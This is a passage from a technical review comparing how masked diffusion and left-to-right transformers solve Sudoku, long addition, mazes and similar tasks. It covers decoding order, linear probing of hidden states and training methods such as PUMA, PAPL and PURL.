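Random masking almost never produces the exact situation that backward decoding needs, with every later token visible and every earlier one hidden. Ma and colleagues therefore changed the masked training so that it left an end portion of random length visible. This raised accuracy to 53.6% with adaptive decoding, but only to 4.0% with random decoding. The model needed a suitable order in both training and decoding. (The remaining gap to 98.7% may also reflect differences between the two networks.)

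### Reading candidates from the output

Training on a solver's order teaches the network to predict a digit, usually in a cell where only one digit is possible, but never to list a cell's candidates. Shah and colleagues nevertheless found that the trained network ranks the possible digits for undecided cells above the impossible ones.

They stopped the network at partly solved grids and recorded its predictions for every empty cell, including cells it would not have filled next. If the solver had $k$ candidates for a cell, they took the network's $k$ most probable digits and measured the fraction that were among the solver's candidates. For example, if the candidates are 2, 3 and 5 and the network's top three are 5, 2 and 8, the overlap is 2/3. The average overlap was 93.19% with 35 cells filled and 99.37% with 75.

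The high scores near the end are less informative than the result at 35 filled cells, where many cells still have more than one candidate. Near the end, most empty cells have only one candidate, so the score just measures how often the network gets the digit right. The test is also limited because it uses the solver's count of candidates and includes only puzzles that the network went on to solve.

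Shah and colleagues read these candidates from the network's output. They did not train a probe on its hidden states, although their abstract refers to linear probing. The result is evidence that the network eliminates digits, but not of how it does so.

### A network that represents rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, examined the internals of a causal transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained on 2.7 million puzzles. The model uses one token for each placement, such as "5 in row 1, column 1", which gives 729 placement tokens.

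The solver first fills cells that have a single candidate, then places digits that have a single possible position in a row, column or box. If it gets stuck, it guesses. Special tokens mark the start of a guess and its failure, so the network learns to make guesses and retract those that fail. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles.

That score includes puzzles that Shah and colleagues left out. Both teams used the same collection of about three million puzzles, and Shah and colleagues' solver got stuck on more than a third of them. If the 150,000 test puzzles are a fair sample, the new network must solve over 90% of these harder puzzles. On such puzzles, Kim and colleagues measured 32.57% for a solver-ordered model and 49.88% for their best masked model. The new network had the advantage of training on them, but its score shows that a left-to-right model can solve hard puzzles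 when it can write out its working.

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the network's hidden states to find out what it represents. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, using learned weights. They applied the probes at the token that ends the list of clues, before the network had placed any digit.

| What the probe predicts | Number of probes | Best result |
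|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether a digit is a candidate for a cell | 729 | 100%, in layers 4 to 6 |
| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 243 | 100%, from the middle layers on |

The pattern makes sense if the network stores which digits each row, column and box already has. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it is absent from all three, and a linear probe can check this by counting the absences. For the blank in row 2, column 8 of the example Sudoku from Ye and colleagues, the digit 5 has three absences. The digit 3 has two, because the column already contains a 3, and the digit 2 has one. A threshold between two and three separates the candidates from the rest.

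The same information does not reveal what a cell contains. The digit 8 is present in the row, the column and the box of that blank, yet the cell is empty. (The contents of each filled cell are still available to the network at the position of the original clue. The probes read only one position.)

The directions of the candidate probes support this account. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was about 0.33 for two cells that share just one row, column or box, about 0.65 for two that share both a box and a row, and near zero for cells that share nothing. These values would be 1/3, 2/3 and 0 if the network had a separate, perpendicular direction for each combination of a digit with a row, column or box, and each candidate direction were the sum of the three that apply to its cell.

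This representation appears at layer 4. A probe trained on any layer from 4 to 7 also works on the others in that range, while probes trained on the first three layers do not work on later ones. The probes' directions stay informative as the network fills the grid, but the thresholds that worked for the sparse starting grid no longer do.

### Do the interventions confirm it?

To test whether the network uses this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed its hidden state when it was about to place a digit, shifting it along the three relevant directions as if the row, column and box already had that digit. The placement's logit (the score that determines its probability) fell by about 25 at layer 4. The network switched to another placement in over 99% of cases, and about three quarters of the new placements were legal.

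The intervention also lowered the score by 14 at the earliest point tested, before the representation had formed, so part of its effect may come from pushing the hidden state directly away from that output token. A control with unrelated directions of the same size would help show how specific the effect is.

Many attention heads in the middle layers read mainly from one box, or from three neighbouring rows or columns. They lower the scores of digits already present there and raise the scores of absent digits. In a controlled test, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages over many puzzles, then measured how the scores of illegal placements changed.

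| Head reads from | Change in its own region | Change in a control region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing a head makes illegal digits more plausible only in the region it reads from, so these heads enforce the rules locally.

The last layer then helps to choose the cell. When a cell has only one candidate left, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine for that cell in 98.77% of cases before the layer's final feed-forward block (a part of each layer that processes every position separately). In that block, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has one candidate left. Ten cells have two such neurons, and the rest have one.

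Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about the same amount. Earlier layers have already given the correct digit the highest score in that cell, so the increase makes the network fill that cell now without changing which digit ranks first.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested the neurons' role on 1,000 grids, each with two single-candidate cells, by disabling the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The correct placement's score fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the other cell's placement rose slightly. This is strong evidence for the neurons' role because the other cell serves as a control on the same grid.

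Shah and colleagues split the task into finding a cell and finding its digit, and the first was harder for their network. Here one token encodes both the cell and the digit, so the network can compare digits in all the cells before it outputs a placement. This may make finding a cell easier, although nobody has tested the two formats with otherwise identical training.

Kniazev and Fijalkow's account covers only cells with a single candidate. It leaves open how the network finds digits with only one possible place left in a row, and how it handles guesses. They studied one architecture and did not test whether training without guesses produces the same circuits.

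### What is known about masked models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable probing or intervention study of a masked diffusion model on Sudoku. Nor does anyone appear to have compared the internal strategies that models trained with the two objectives use on Sudoku under matched conditions. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes research on the internal mechanisms of masked diffusion models as still emerging.

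The closest Sudoku evidence comes from recurrent networks that repeatedly revise a representation of the whole grid. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read violations of the row, column and box rules from such a network, and that more complex probes gained less than 1%. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) had less success in tracing the rules to particular components. The sensitivity of one cell's representation to small changes in another clearly followed rows, columns and boxes, but the effects of swapping parts of the hidden states or removing individual features hardly did.

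A network that processes the whole grid at once may therefore represent the same rules in a more distributed way than the causal transformer does. Such networks are trained differently from masked diffusion models, so the result is at most weak evidence about how masked diffusion models represent the rules.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the two objectives more directly, on Countdown. They used two left-to-right language models with 7 billion parameters and two masked models that other researchers had made by training them further. For each model, they estimated how much every internal connection contributed to the correct output and kept the 1,000 most important. They did the same on a language task of choosing the right name in a short story. The table gives the approximate overlaps between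 these sets of connections, calculated from the paper's similarity scores, and the connections' average layer, weighted by importance.

| Task | Model pair | Shared connections | Average layer, left-to-right | Average layer, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA 2 and DiffuLLaMA | 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
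| Countdown | LLaMA 2 and DiffuLLaMA | 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

On Countdown, the masked models rely on almost entirely different connections, and the important ones lie much earlier in the network. Kong and colleagues included only problems that both models in a pair solved, so failed answers cannot explain the difference. These problems were about a fifth of the total, and probably the easier ones.

The cause is less clear because the further training changed the objective, the attention and the data together. Kong and colleagues do not attribute the shift to any one of them. A smaller shift towards early layers also appeared on a number-comparison task that a model can solve from left to right, so such shifts are not unique to problems that need lookahead.

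The order in which a masked model fills a Sudoku grid cannot show what the model represents. A model that fills the single-candidate cells first may track the digits in each row, column and box, as the causal transformer does, or it may have already worked out most of the grid and be slightly more certain of the easy cells. The confidence rule would produce the same order in both cases.

Mistakes are also ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues observed a masked model filling cells too early when those cells required search. We can't tell from the order whether the network had eliminated the wrong candidates or was too confident in one of several remaining candidates.

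Kniazev and Fijalkow's method could help distinguish between these explanations. One could train a masked and a left-to-right transformer of the same size on the same puzzles, then probe the masked model's hidden states at each blank for the digits in that blank's row, column and box. If the masked model uses this information, editing the hidden state to add a digit to those the probe finds should lower that digit's probability in the blank, while an equally large edit in an unrelated direction should not.

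## When confidence picks the wrong order, and what training on that order does

The confidence rule works well on Sudoku because the cell a network predicts with the most confidence is usually one whose value the filled cells already determine. On other tasks, a network can predict a token with high confidence before it has the information that determines that token. Kim and No demonstrated this with long addition, where it is easy to trace what each digit depends on.

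### Carries that come from far away

```
carry in     1 1 1 1 0
             5 4 7 2 8
           + 1 5 2 7 6
           -----------
             7 0 0 0 4
```

The rightmost column adds up to 14 and produces a carry. The next three columns each add up to 9, so they pass on whatever carry they receive. The leftmost digit of the answer is therefore 5+1+1=7. If the lower number ended in 0 instead of 6, there would be no carry and the answer would be 69998.

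Kim and No call a run of columns that each add up to 9 a *carry chain*, and they call the column to its left the head. The head here is 5+1, and its digit depends on a column four places away.

Long chains are rare. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so all three columns below a given digit add up to 9 one time in 1,000. A network that uses only those three columns gets almost every carry right in ordinary additions and learns to give its answers high probabilities. On a long chain it applies the same rule with the same confidence, even though the chain starts outside those columns. Kim and No call this the *confidence shortcut*. In the example, such a network would compute that 5+1 sends no carry onwards, treat the incoming carry as zero too, and output 6.

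Filling in the answer from right to left avoids the problem. Once the 4 is in place, the network can tell that the rightmost column produced a carry, because 8+6 is more than 4. The next digit is 0, and a 0 under two digits that add up to 9 means that the column received a carry and produced one. For each digit, the network needs only the column next to it, much as a model working back from the goal of a star graph needs only one lookup for each node on the path.

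Kim and No trained a two-layer masked model with 350,000 parameters on 20,000 additions of 32-digit numbers. The model made no mistakes on ordinary additions with either decoding order. On additions with a chain of at least 28 columns, it got 99.2% completely right with the confidence rule and 100% from right to left.

That gap is small, and chains this long are far outside the training data, since a set of 20,000 random additions would most likely contain no chain longer than about six columns. So the network learned a way of handling carries that works on chains longer than those in its training data, but the confidence rule occasionally fails to use it.

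The gap was larger for the masked language model LLaDA-8B. On 200 additions with chains of 28 columns, it failed 17 times (8.5%) when it filled in digits by the confidence rule and never when it worked from right to left. In 15 of the 17 failures, the digit at the head of the chain was wrong. LLaDA gave these wrong digits an average probability of 0.96 and wrote them while about half the chain was still hidden.

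The confidence rule was still far better than random order, which solved 48.5% of these additions. The confidence rule failed more often on chains of eight columns (13%) than on chains of 28, so its failure rate didn't simply increase with length.

### Training on the order that decoding uses

Random masking trains a network on many partial answers that the confidence rule would never produce. *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (Peng, Bezemek et al., 2025) shows that the network can therefore decode worse than its masked loss implies.

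Suppose a network writes a two-token answer correctly with probability 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The masked loss averages over both orders, which gives $(-\log 0.8-\log 0.4)/2=0.57$. If the confidence rule chooses the worse order, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer is $-\log 0.4=0.92$. The masked loss is normally an upper bound on this value, but Peng and colleagues prove that confidence-based decoding can exceed the bound.

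Their method, PAPL, keeps the random masks but gives more weight to the tokens that the network already predicts well, since those are the ones the decoder is likely to fill next. It has three steps:

1. The network predicts all the hidden tokens $M$ of a randomly masked answer, giving the correct token at position $i$ a probability $p_i$.
2. Each hidden position gets a share $w_i=p_i/\sum_{j\in M}p_j$.
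3. Training multiplies the cost at each position by $1+\alpha w_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect.

If three hidden tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their shares are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and with $\alpha=1$ their weights are 1.60, 1.33 and 1.07. Ye and colleagues did the opposite on Countdown, giving more weight to the tokens that the network predicted badly.

Peng and colleagues tested PAPL on proteins, text and code. On a set of programming problems, the share the model solved within ten attempts rose from 31.1% to 38.4%.

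In *Stop Training for the Worst*, Kim, Geuter and colleagues instead changed which partial answers the network trains on. Their method, PUMA, works through each training puzzle in roughly the order that the decoder would:

1. Start with every answer token hidden.
2. Run the network and update its weights, using the loss on the hidden tokens.
3. Pick the hidden positions where the network is most confident, and fill them with the correct tokens from the solution.
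4. Go back to step 2 until the answer is complete, then start on a new puzzle.

This amounts to teacher forcing in an order set by the network's confidence. Each run of the network produces both the loss and the confidence scores, so the method needs no extra runs. To avoid spending time on positions the network has already learned, PUMA also fills in every position with a confidence above 0.9.

Choosing the positions this way does not distort what the network should predict, because the choice depends only on visible tokens. If the program instead filled in a Sudoku cell early whenever its hidden digit was a 5, a cell that stayed blank would be less likely to contain a 5, and the network would learn to rely on a clue that doesn't exist at test time. Kim, Geuter and colleagues prove that PUMA avoids this distortion. Their proof covers only the partial answers that PUMA visits, though, so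 if a different order turns out to be better, it doesn't guarantee correct predictions on the other partial answers that order would visit.

PAPL does not have this property, because its weights depend on the hidden tokens, and it can therefore make a network more confident than the data justify. For example, an answer might have two hidden tokens, one certain and the other an A in three quarters of the examples and a B in the rest. The ideal prediction gives A a probability of 0.75, but PAPL gives more weight to the examples where A is correct. If each update treats the weights as constants, the predicted probability of A settles at about 0.79 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.86 with $\alpha=5$.

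Kim, Geuter and colleagues also prove that PUMA can need exponentially fewer training examples than random masking. In their construction, one token depends on many other values, say 20, so a partial answer is informative about that token only when all 20 are visible and the token itself is hidden. Random masking at a fixed rate of 1/2 produces such a partial answer about once in two million masks, while an order that fills in the 20 values first produces one per example.

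The exponential gap depends on that fixed rate. Ordinary masked training draws a new masking rate each time, and the useful mask then comes up with probability

$$\int_0^1 \lambda(1-\lambda)^{20}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{21\times 22}=\frac{1}{462}.$$

With the ideal order, one partial answer in 21 is the useful one. That is still 22 times the share under random masking, but the advantage now grows only in proportion to the number of values.

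The measured speed-ups are smaller. On Sudoku, PUMA reached the 90.1% puzzle accuracy mentioned earlier and learned 1.7 times as fast as ordinary masked training. On school maths problems with short Python programs as answers, it cut the number of training steps by a factor of up to 2.3. Each step took slightly longer in the paper's implementation, so training time fell by a factor closer to 2.1. PAPL did not help on either task and often did some harm.

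Zheng and colleagues also trained a PUMA model on Sudoku. It beat their ordinary masked model both with the confidence rule and in random order, where puzzle accuracy rose from 11.1% to 32.1%. The gain in random order is a little surprising, because PUMA focuses training on the partial grids that the confidence rule produces.

### Results on five tasks

Kim and No compared ordinary masks, PAPL and PUMA on five tasks, using the same network, training examples and number of updates for all three methods. The table also gives the accuracy on each task with an order based on a known way of solving it. The Sudoku rows give cell accuracy, and the other rows give the share of answers that were entirely correct.

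| Task | Decoding order | Ordinary masks | PAPL | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, chains of 28 or more | confidence | 99.2% | 2.6% | 90.8% |
| | right to left | 100% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Maze, corridors of 60 or more cells | confidence | 93.0% | 56.0% | 67.5% |
| | dead ends first | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| ListOps, depth 5 | confidence | 99.6% | 46.6% | 83.0% |
| | inner operations first | 99.6% | 47.8% | 78.2% |
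| Countdown, four numbers | confidence | 53.0% | 51.8% | 31.7% |
| | one equation at a time | 49.7% | 46.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku-Extreme, blank cells | confidence | 62.9% | 63.0% | 75.3% |
| | solver order | 57.8% | 58.1% | 63.1% |

On ordinary additions, the PUMA model and the PAPL model with $\alpha=1$ both got 99.9% right, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. The PUMA model's errors on long chains come mostly from filling the head too early. In 32.9% of the additions that Kim and No analysed, it filled the head before any digit of the chain, compared with 0.2% for ordinary masks. All 751 of these early digits followed the local rule, which was right 441 times and wrong 310 times. Those 310 cases make up 93% of the PUMA model's failures in the analysis.

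PAPL's collapse is harder to explain. The extra weights always add up to $\alpha$, so with $\alpha=1$ and 16 hidden digits, the average weight rises only from 1 to about 1.06. Kim and No analyzed errors for ordinary masks and PUMA, which does not explain why such a small change to the weights had such a large effect. With $\alpha=5$, the setting for the other four tasks, PAPL failed even on ordinary additions.

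In the maze task, the network labels each open cell as on or off the only route from start to goal. Deep inside a long corridor, nearby cells look the same whether or not the corridor belongs to the route. In nearly all the failures that Kim and No analysed, the PUMA and PAPL models left out a stretch of the route. The model trained with ordinary masks more often added a side branch.

In ListOps, the network writes the value of every operation in a nested expression on digits. For SUM(MAX(2,7), MIN(8,5)), where SUM keeps only the last digit, the answer is 7, 5, 2. Depth is the number of levels of nested operations, which is two in this example. All three methods solved every expression of depth 1 or 2, and their results differed only at greater depths. At depth 6, one level deeper than the training data, accuracy fell to 33.0% with ordinary masks and 20.3% with PUMA.

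On Countdown, PUMA lost the most on puzzles that should be easy. When a puzzle had at least 11 recorded solutions, PUMA solved 36.4%, compared with 98.1% for ordinary masks. When it had at most three, PUMA was slightly ahead, with 21.9% against 19.0%. PUMA also completed 99.2% of all the puzzles when Kim and No filled in a random half of a correct answer. It can evidently finish a solution but often fails to start one. (Half an answer gives away a lot, because each intermediate result appears in two equations.)

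PUMA clearly helped on only one of the five tasks, Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of particularly hard puzzles. The gain was largest on the hardest 1% of puzzles, where cell accuracy rose from 35.7% to 60.9%. PAPL made almost no difference.

### Why Sudoku is different

PUMA reinforces whatever order the network's confidence produces, so its effect should depend on what makes the network confident. When the task is adding numbers, a local rule is right almost every time without tracing the carry to its source. ListOps allows a similar shortcut. The larger of 8 and an unknown digit is 8 nine times out of ten if all digits are equally likely, so a network can be fairly sure of MAX(8, …) without working out the inner expression.

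Sudoku has fewer such rules. When a cell still has two candidates, no check as simple as looking at its row will pick the right one 99% of the time. The network can usually become confident in a digit only by ruling out the others, so the cells it fills first tend to be ones whose digits are already determined. Training on the resulting grids then gives it practice on the next deductions.

Rare hard cases make the problem worse. Long carry chains almost never appear in the addition training data, deep expressions are less frequent than shallow ones, and long corridors are uncommon in random mazes, so taking a shortcut adds little to a network's training loss. Most Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, by contrast, need more than a simple local check. To separate the two explanations, one could add long chains to the addition training data and see whether PUMA's errors disappear.

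Countdown does not fit this account well. It is the only one of the five tasks with several acceptable answers, so the puzzle alone often doesn't determine the first equation. This ambiguity might make confidence a poor guide at the start, but ordinary masked training can handle it. Kim and No suggest that PUMA's narrower range of partial answers may be the cause, but they don't test this.

### Which losses a better order repairs

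On addition, decoding from right to left restores the PUMA model to 100%. The model can still predict the head correctly when the chain is in place, so its training damaged the choice of order but left the digit predictions intact. The PAPL model stays at 3.0%, so its predictions fail even when each needs only the neighbouring column.

For both PUMA and PAPL, a better order also repairs most of the maze errors, but here the order itself does much of the work. A program removes dead ends one after another until only the route remains, and the network labels the cells in the same sequence. The program has therefore solved the maze before the network starts. The network only has to recognise that a cell is off the route when all but one of its neighbours are walls or already off the route. (With corridors of at least 20 to 30 cells, this order was actually worse than confidence for the model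 trained with ordinary masks, at about 95% against 99%.)

The PUMA model does not recover comparably on ListOps or Countdown. On ListOps, solving the inner operations first gives the network every value it needs, yet the PUMA model's accuracy at depth 5 falls slightly. On Countdown puzzles with many solutions, writing one equation at a time raises its accuracy from 36.4% to 53.7%, still far below the 97.3% that a model trained with ordinary masks reaches in the same order. In both cases, PUMA's training has made the predictions themselves worse.

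The confidence shortcut remained when Kim and No repeated the addition experiment with a network 26 times as large. The PUMA model's accuracy on the longest chains fell from 90.8% to 73.0% with the confidence rule, while the model trained with ordinary masks reached 99.6%.

A network may already contain the information needed for a better order. Kim and No trained a linear probe on the hidden states to recognise digits whose incoming carry could be read from the neighbouring column, then used the probe to choose which digit to fill next. On 180 additions with long carry chains, correct answers rose from 141 to 180 for PUMA and from 165 to 179 for LLaDA. These two networks therefore represent which digits are ready, although their confidence does not reliably reflect it. The probe made the other two models worse. Correct answers fell from 175 to 167 for the model trained with ordinary masks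 and from 74 to 43 for PAPL.

### Revising filled positions

An early mistake would matter less if the decoder could correct it later. The simplest way is *remasking*, which hides some of the filled tokens and has the network predict them again, but it is hard to identify which tokens are wrong. Selecting tokens with low confidence tends to miss the errors that the confidence shortcut causes, because the network assigned those tokens a probability near 1 when it filled them in.

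Kim and No tried several methods on the PUMA model's additions with the longest chains:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No revision | 90.1% |
| Remasking tokens that had low confidence | 90.9% |
| Repeated remasking at a fixed rate | 93.1% |
| PRISM, a learned score for each token's quality | 95.1% |
| Hiding part of the finished answer and filling it again | 96.5% |
| Checking each digit of the finished answer in turn | 99.9% |

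The last method hides one digit at a time and computes how probable that digit is, given all the others. Suppose the network has written 60004 in the example above. When the program hides the 6, the 0 next to it shows that a carry passed through, so the network can predict that the digit should be 7. Each round of checking takes 33 runs of the network.

The same method barely helps on mazes, where it raised PUMA from 67.5% to 68.5%. Errors there usually cover a whole stretch of corridor, so when the program hides one wrong cell, the wrong cells around it still support the mistake. The method also doesn't correct PAPL's errors on addition, because that model cannot predict the correct digit even when it sees the rest of the answer.

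Zheng and colleagues trained a network specifically to revise its answers. Their method, PURL, starts with partial answers chosen as in PUMA, then replaces a few visible tokens with wrong ones drawn from the network's own predictions. The network learns to restore the correct tokens and leave the others alone. Two small extra outputs learn to identify which visible tokens are wrong and which hidden positions to fill next. At test time, one run of the network is enough to fill some positions and revise others.

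| Cells filled per step | Ordinary masks | PUMA | PURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.31% | 98.06% | 98.30% |
| 8 | 85.17% | 96.46% | 96.76% |
| 16 | 61.58% | 90.39% | 90.40% |
| 32 | 18.01% | 57.35% | 71.60% |

These are puzzle accuracies on Sudoku, with the first two models using the confidence rule. At up to 16 cells per step, PUMA achieves nearly all the improvement over ordinary masks. PURL is more accurate than PUMA at 32 cells per step, when the network fills so many cells at once that they often contradict each other. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because PURL also learns its own order for filling cells.

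On maths problems tested by Zheng and colleagues, PURL solved 55.0% and PUMA at most 43.8% when both filled one token per step. PURL changed almost no tokens after writing them, so the gain must come from the training and the learned order. In a separate comparison with the same network and order, allowing revision did improve results, by 6.0 to 10.6 percentage points.

Revision worked best late in generation. In another maths experiment, the model solved 19.0% of the problems without revision, 26.5% when it could revise at any time, and 30.6% when it could revise only after 90% of the answer was filled in. The network also needed explicit training to keep correct tokens. Without the part of the loss that trained this, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 7.5% when the model filled eight tokens per step.

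Nobody appears to have tried PURL on long carries. That would be a good test because the wrong tokens in its training come from the network's own predictions and could include the confident mistakes that remasking misses. But if the training data still contains no long chains, the network may never learn to recognise them.

### Learning carries and learning linear functions

Ordinary masked training is the safer choice on most of Kim and No's tasks, but their experiments don't include a left-to-right model. Jeong and Park compared masked and left-to-right training in a 2026 workshop paper, *Masked Diffusion Training Induces Resampling-like Carry Representations in Addition*. They trained one-layer transformers to add six-digit numbers, using only examples with few carries, and tested them on additions with more than two carries. The masked models did better than the left-to-right ones.

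Jeong and Park traced the difference to how the networks represent carries. In both kinds of model, attention gathers the information for the basic addition, and the feed-forward block makes the answer easier to read out. But in the masked models, more of the variation in the hidden states after attention lies along the direction that separates "carry" from "no carry". When they froze the earlier representations and retrained only the feed-forward block, the models ranked in the same order, which suggests that the masked models' advantage was already present in the representations attention produced.

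Resampling the training data largely closed the gap for the left-to-right models. So on this task, masked training seems to have an effect that a left-to-right model can also get from better-chosen examples. The result also fits the idea that a network's handling of carries depends heavily on the carries in its training data.

The ranking reverses on linear regression. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, each sequence has its own hidden list of weights $w$, and every output is the weighted sum $y=w\cdot x$. With two weights, for example, if the input (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −1, then the weights are 3 and −1, and (2, 1) must give 5. The real sequences have 10, 15 or 20 weights, and the model gets 20 solved examples before it predicts the outputs for 20 new inputs.

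The left-to-right model learned this almost perfectly at all three sizes. The ordinary masked model trained unstably and still had large errors with 20 weights. Wang and colleagues report that the failed models had a mean squared error of about the number of weights. A model that always answered 0 would get the same error if the inputs and weights came from standard normal distributions.

A better decoding order helps little in the regression problem because the 20 solved examples are enough to determine the weights. The model can calculate each new output directly from the weights, so revealing other outputs doesn't make the prediction easier, whereas some masks in a Sudoku or a star graph turn a hard prediction into an easy one.

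Bidirectional attention does not prevent learning either. Jigsaw, which writes each block from left to right, uses the same bidirectional network as the masked model, but restricts what each block can attend to. With blocks of four tokens, it learned the task as well as the left-to-right model. A hybrid that works through the blocks from left to right but trains with random masks inside them failed with 20 weights.

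Wang and colleagues conclude that a strict local order suits the task, and that random masking weakens this order by spreading training over many orders. However, Scatter also writes each block from left to right, and with 20 weights its error leveled off well above zero. Local order therefore helps but is not enough by itself. The exact cause is unclear because the hybrids differ both in the order of their predictions and in which other tokens the network can use.
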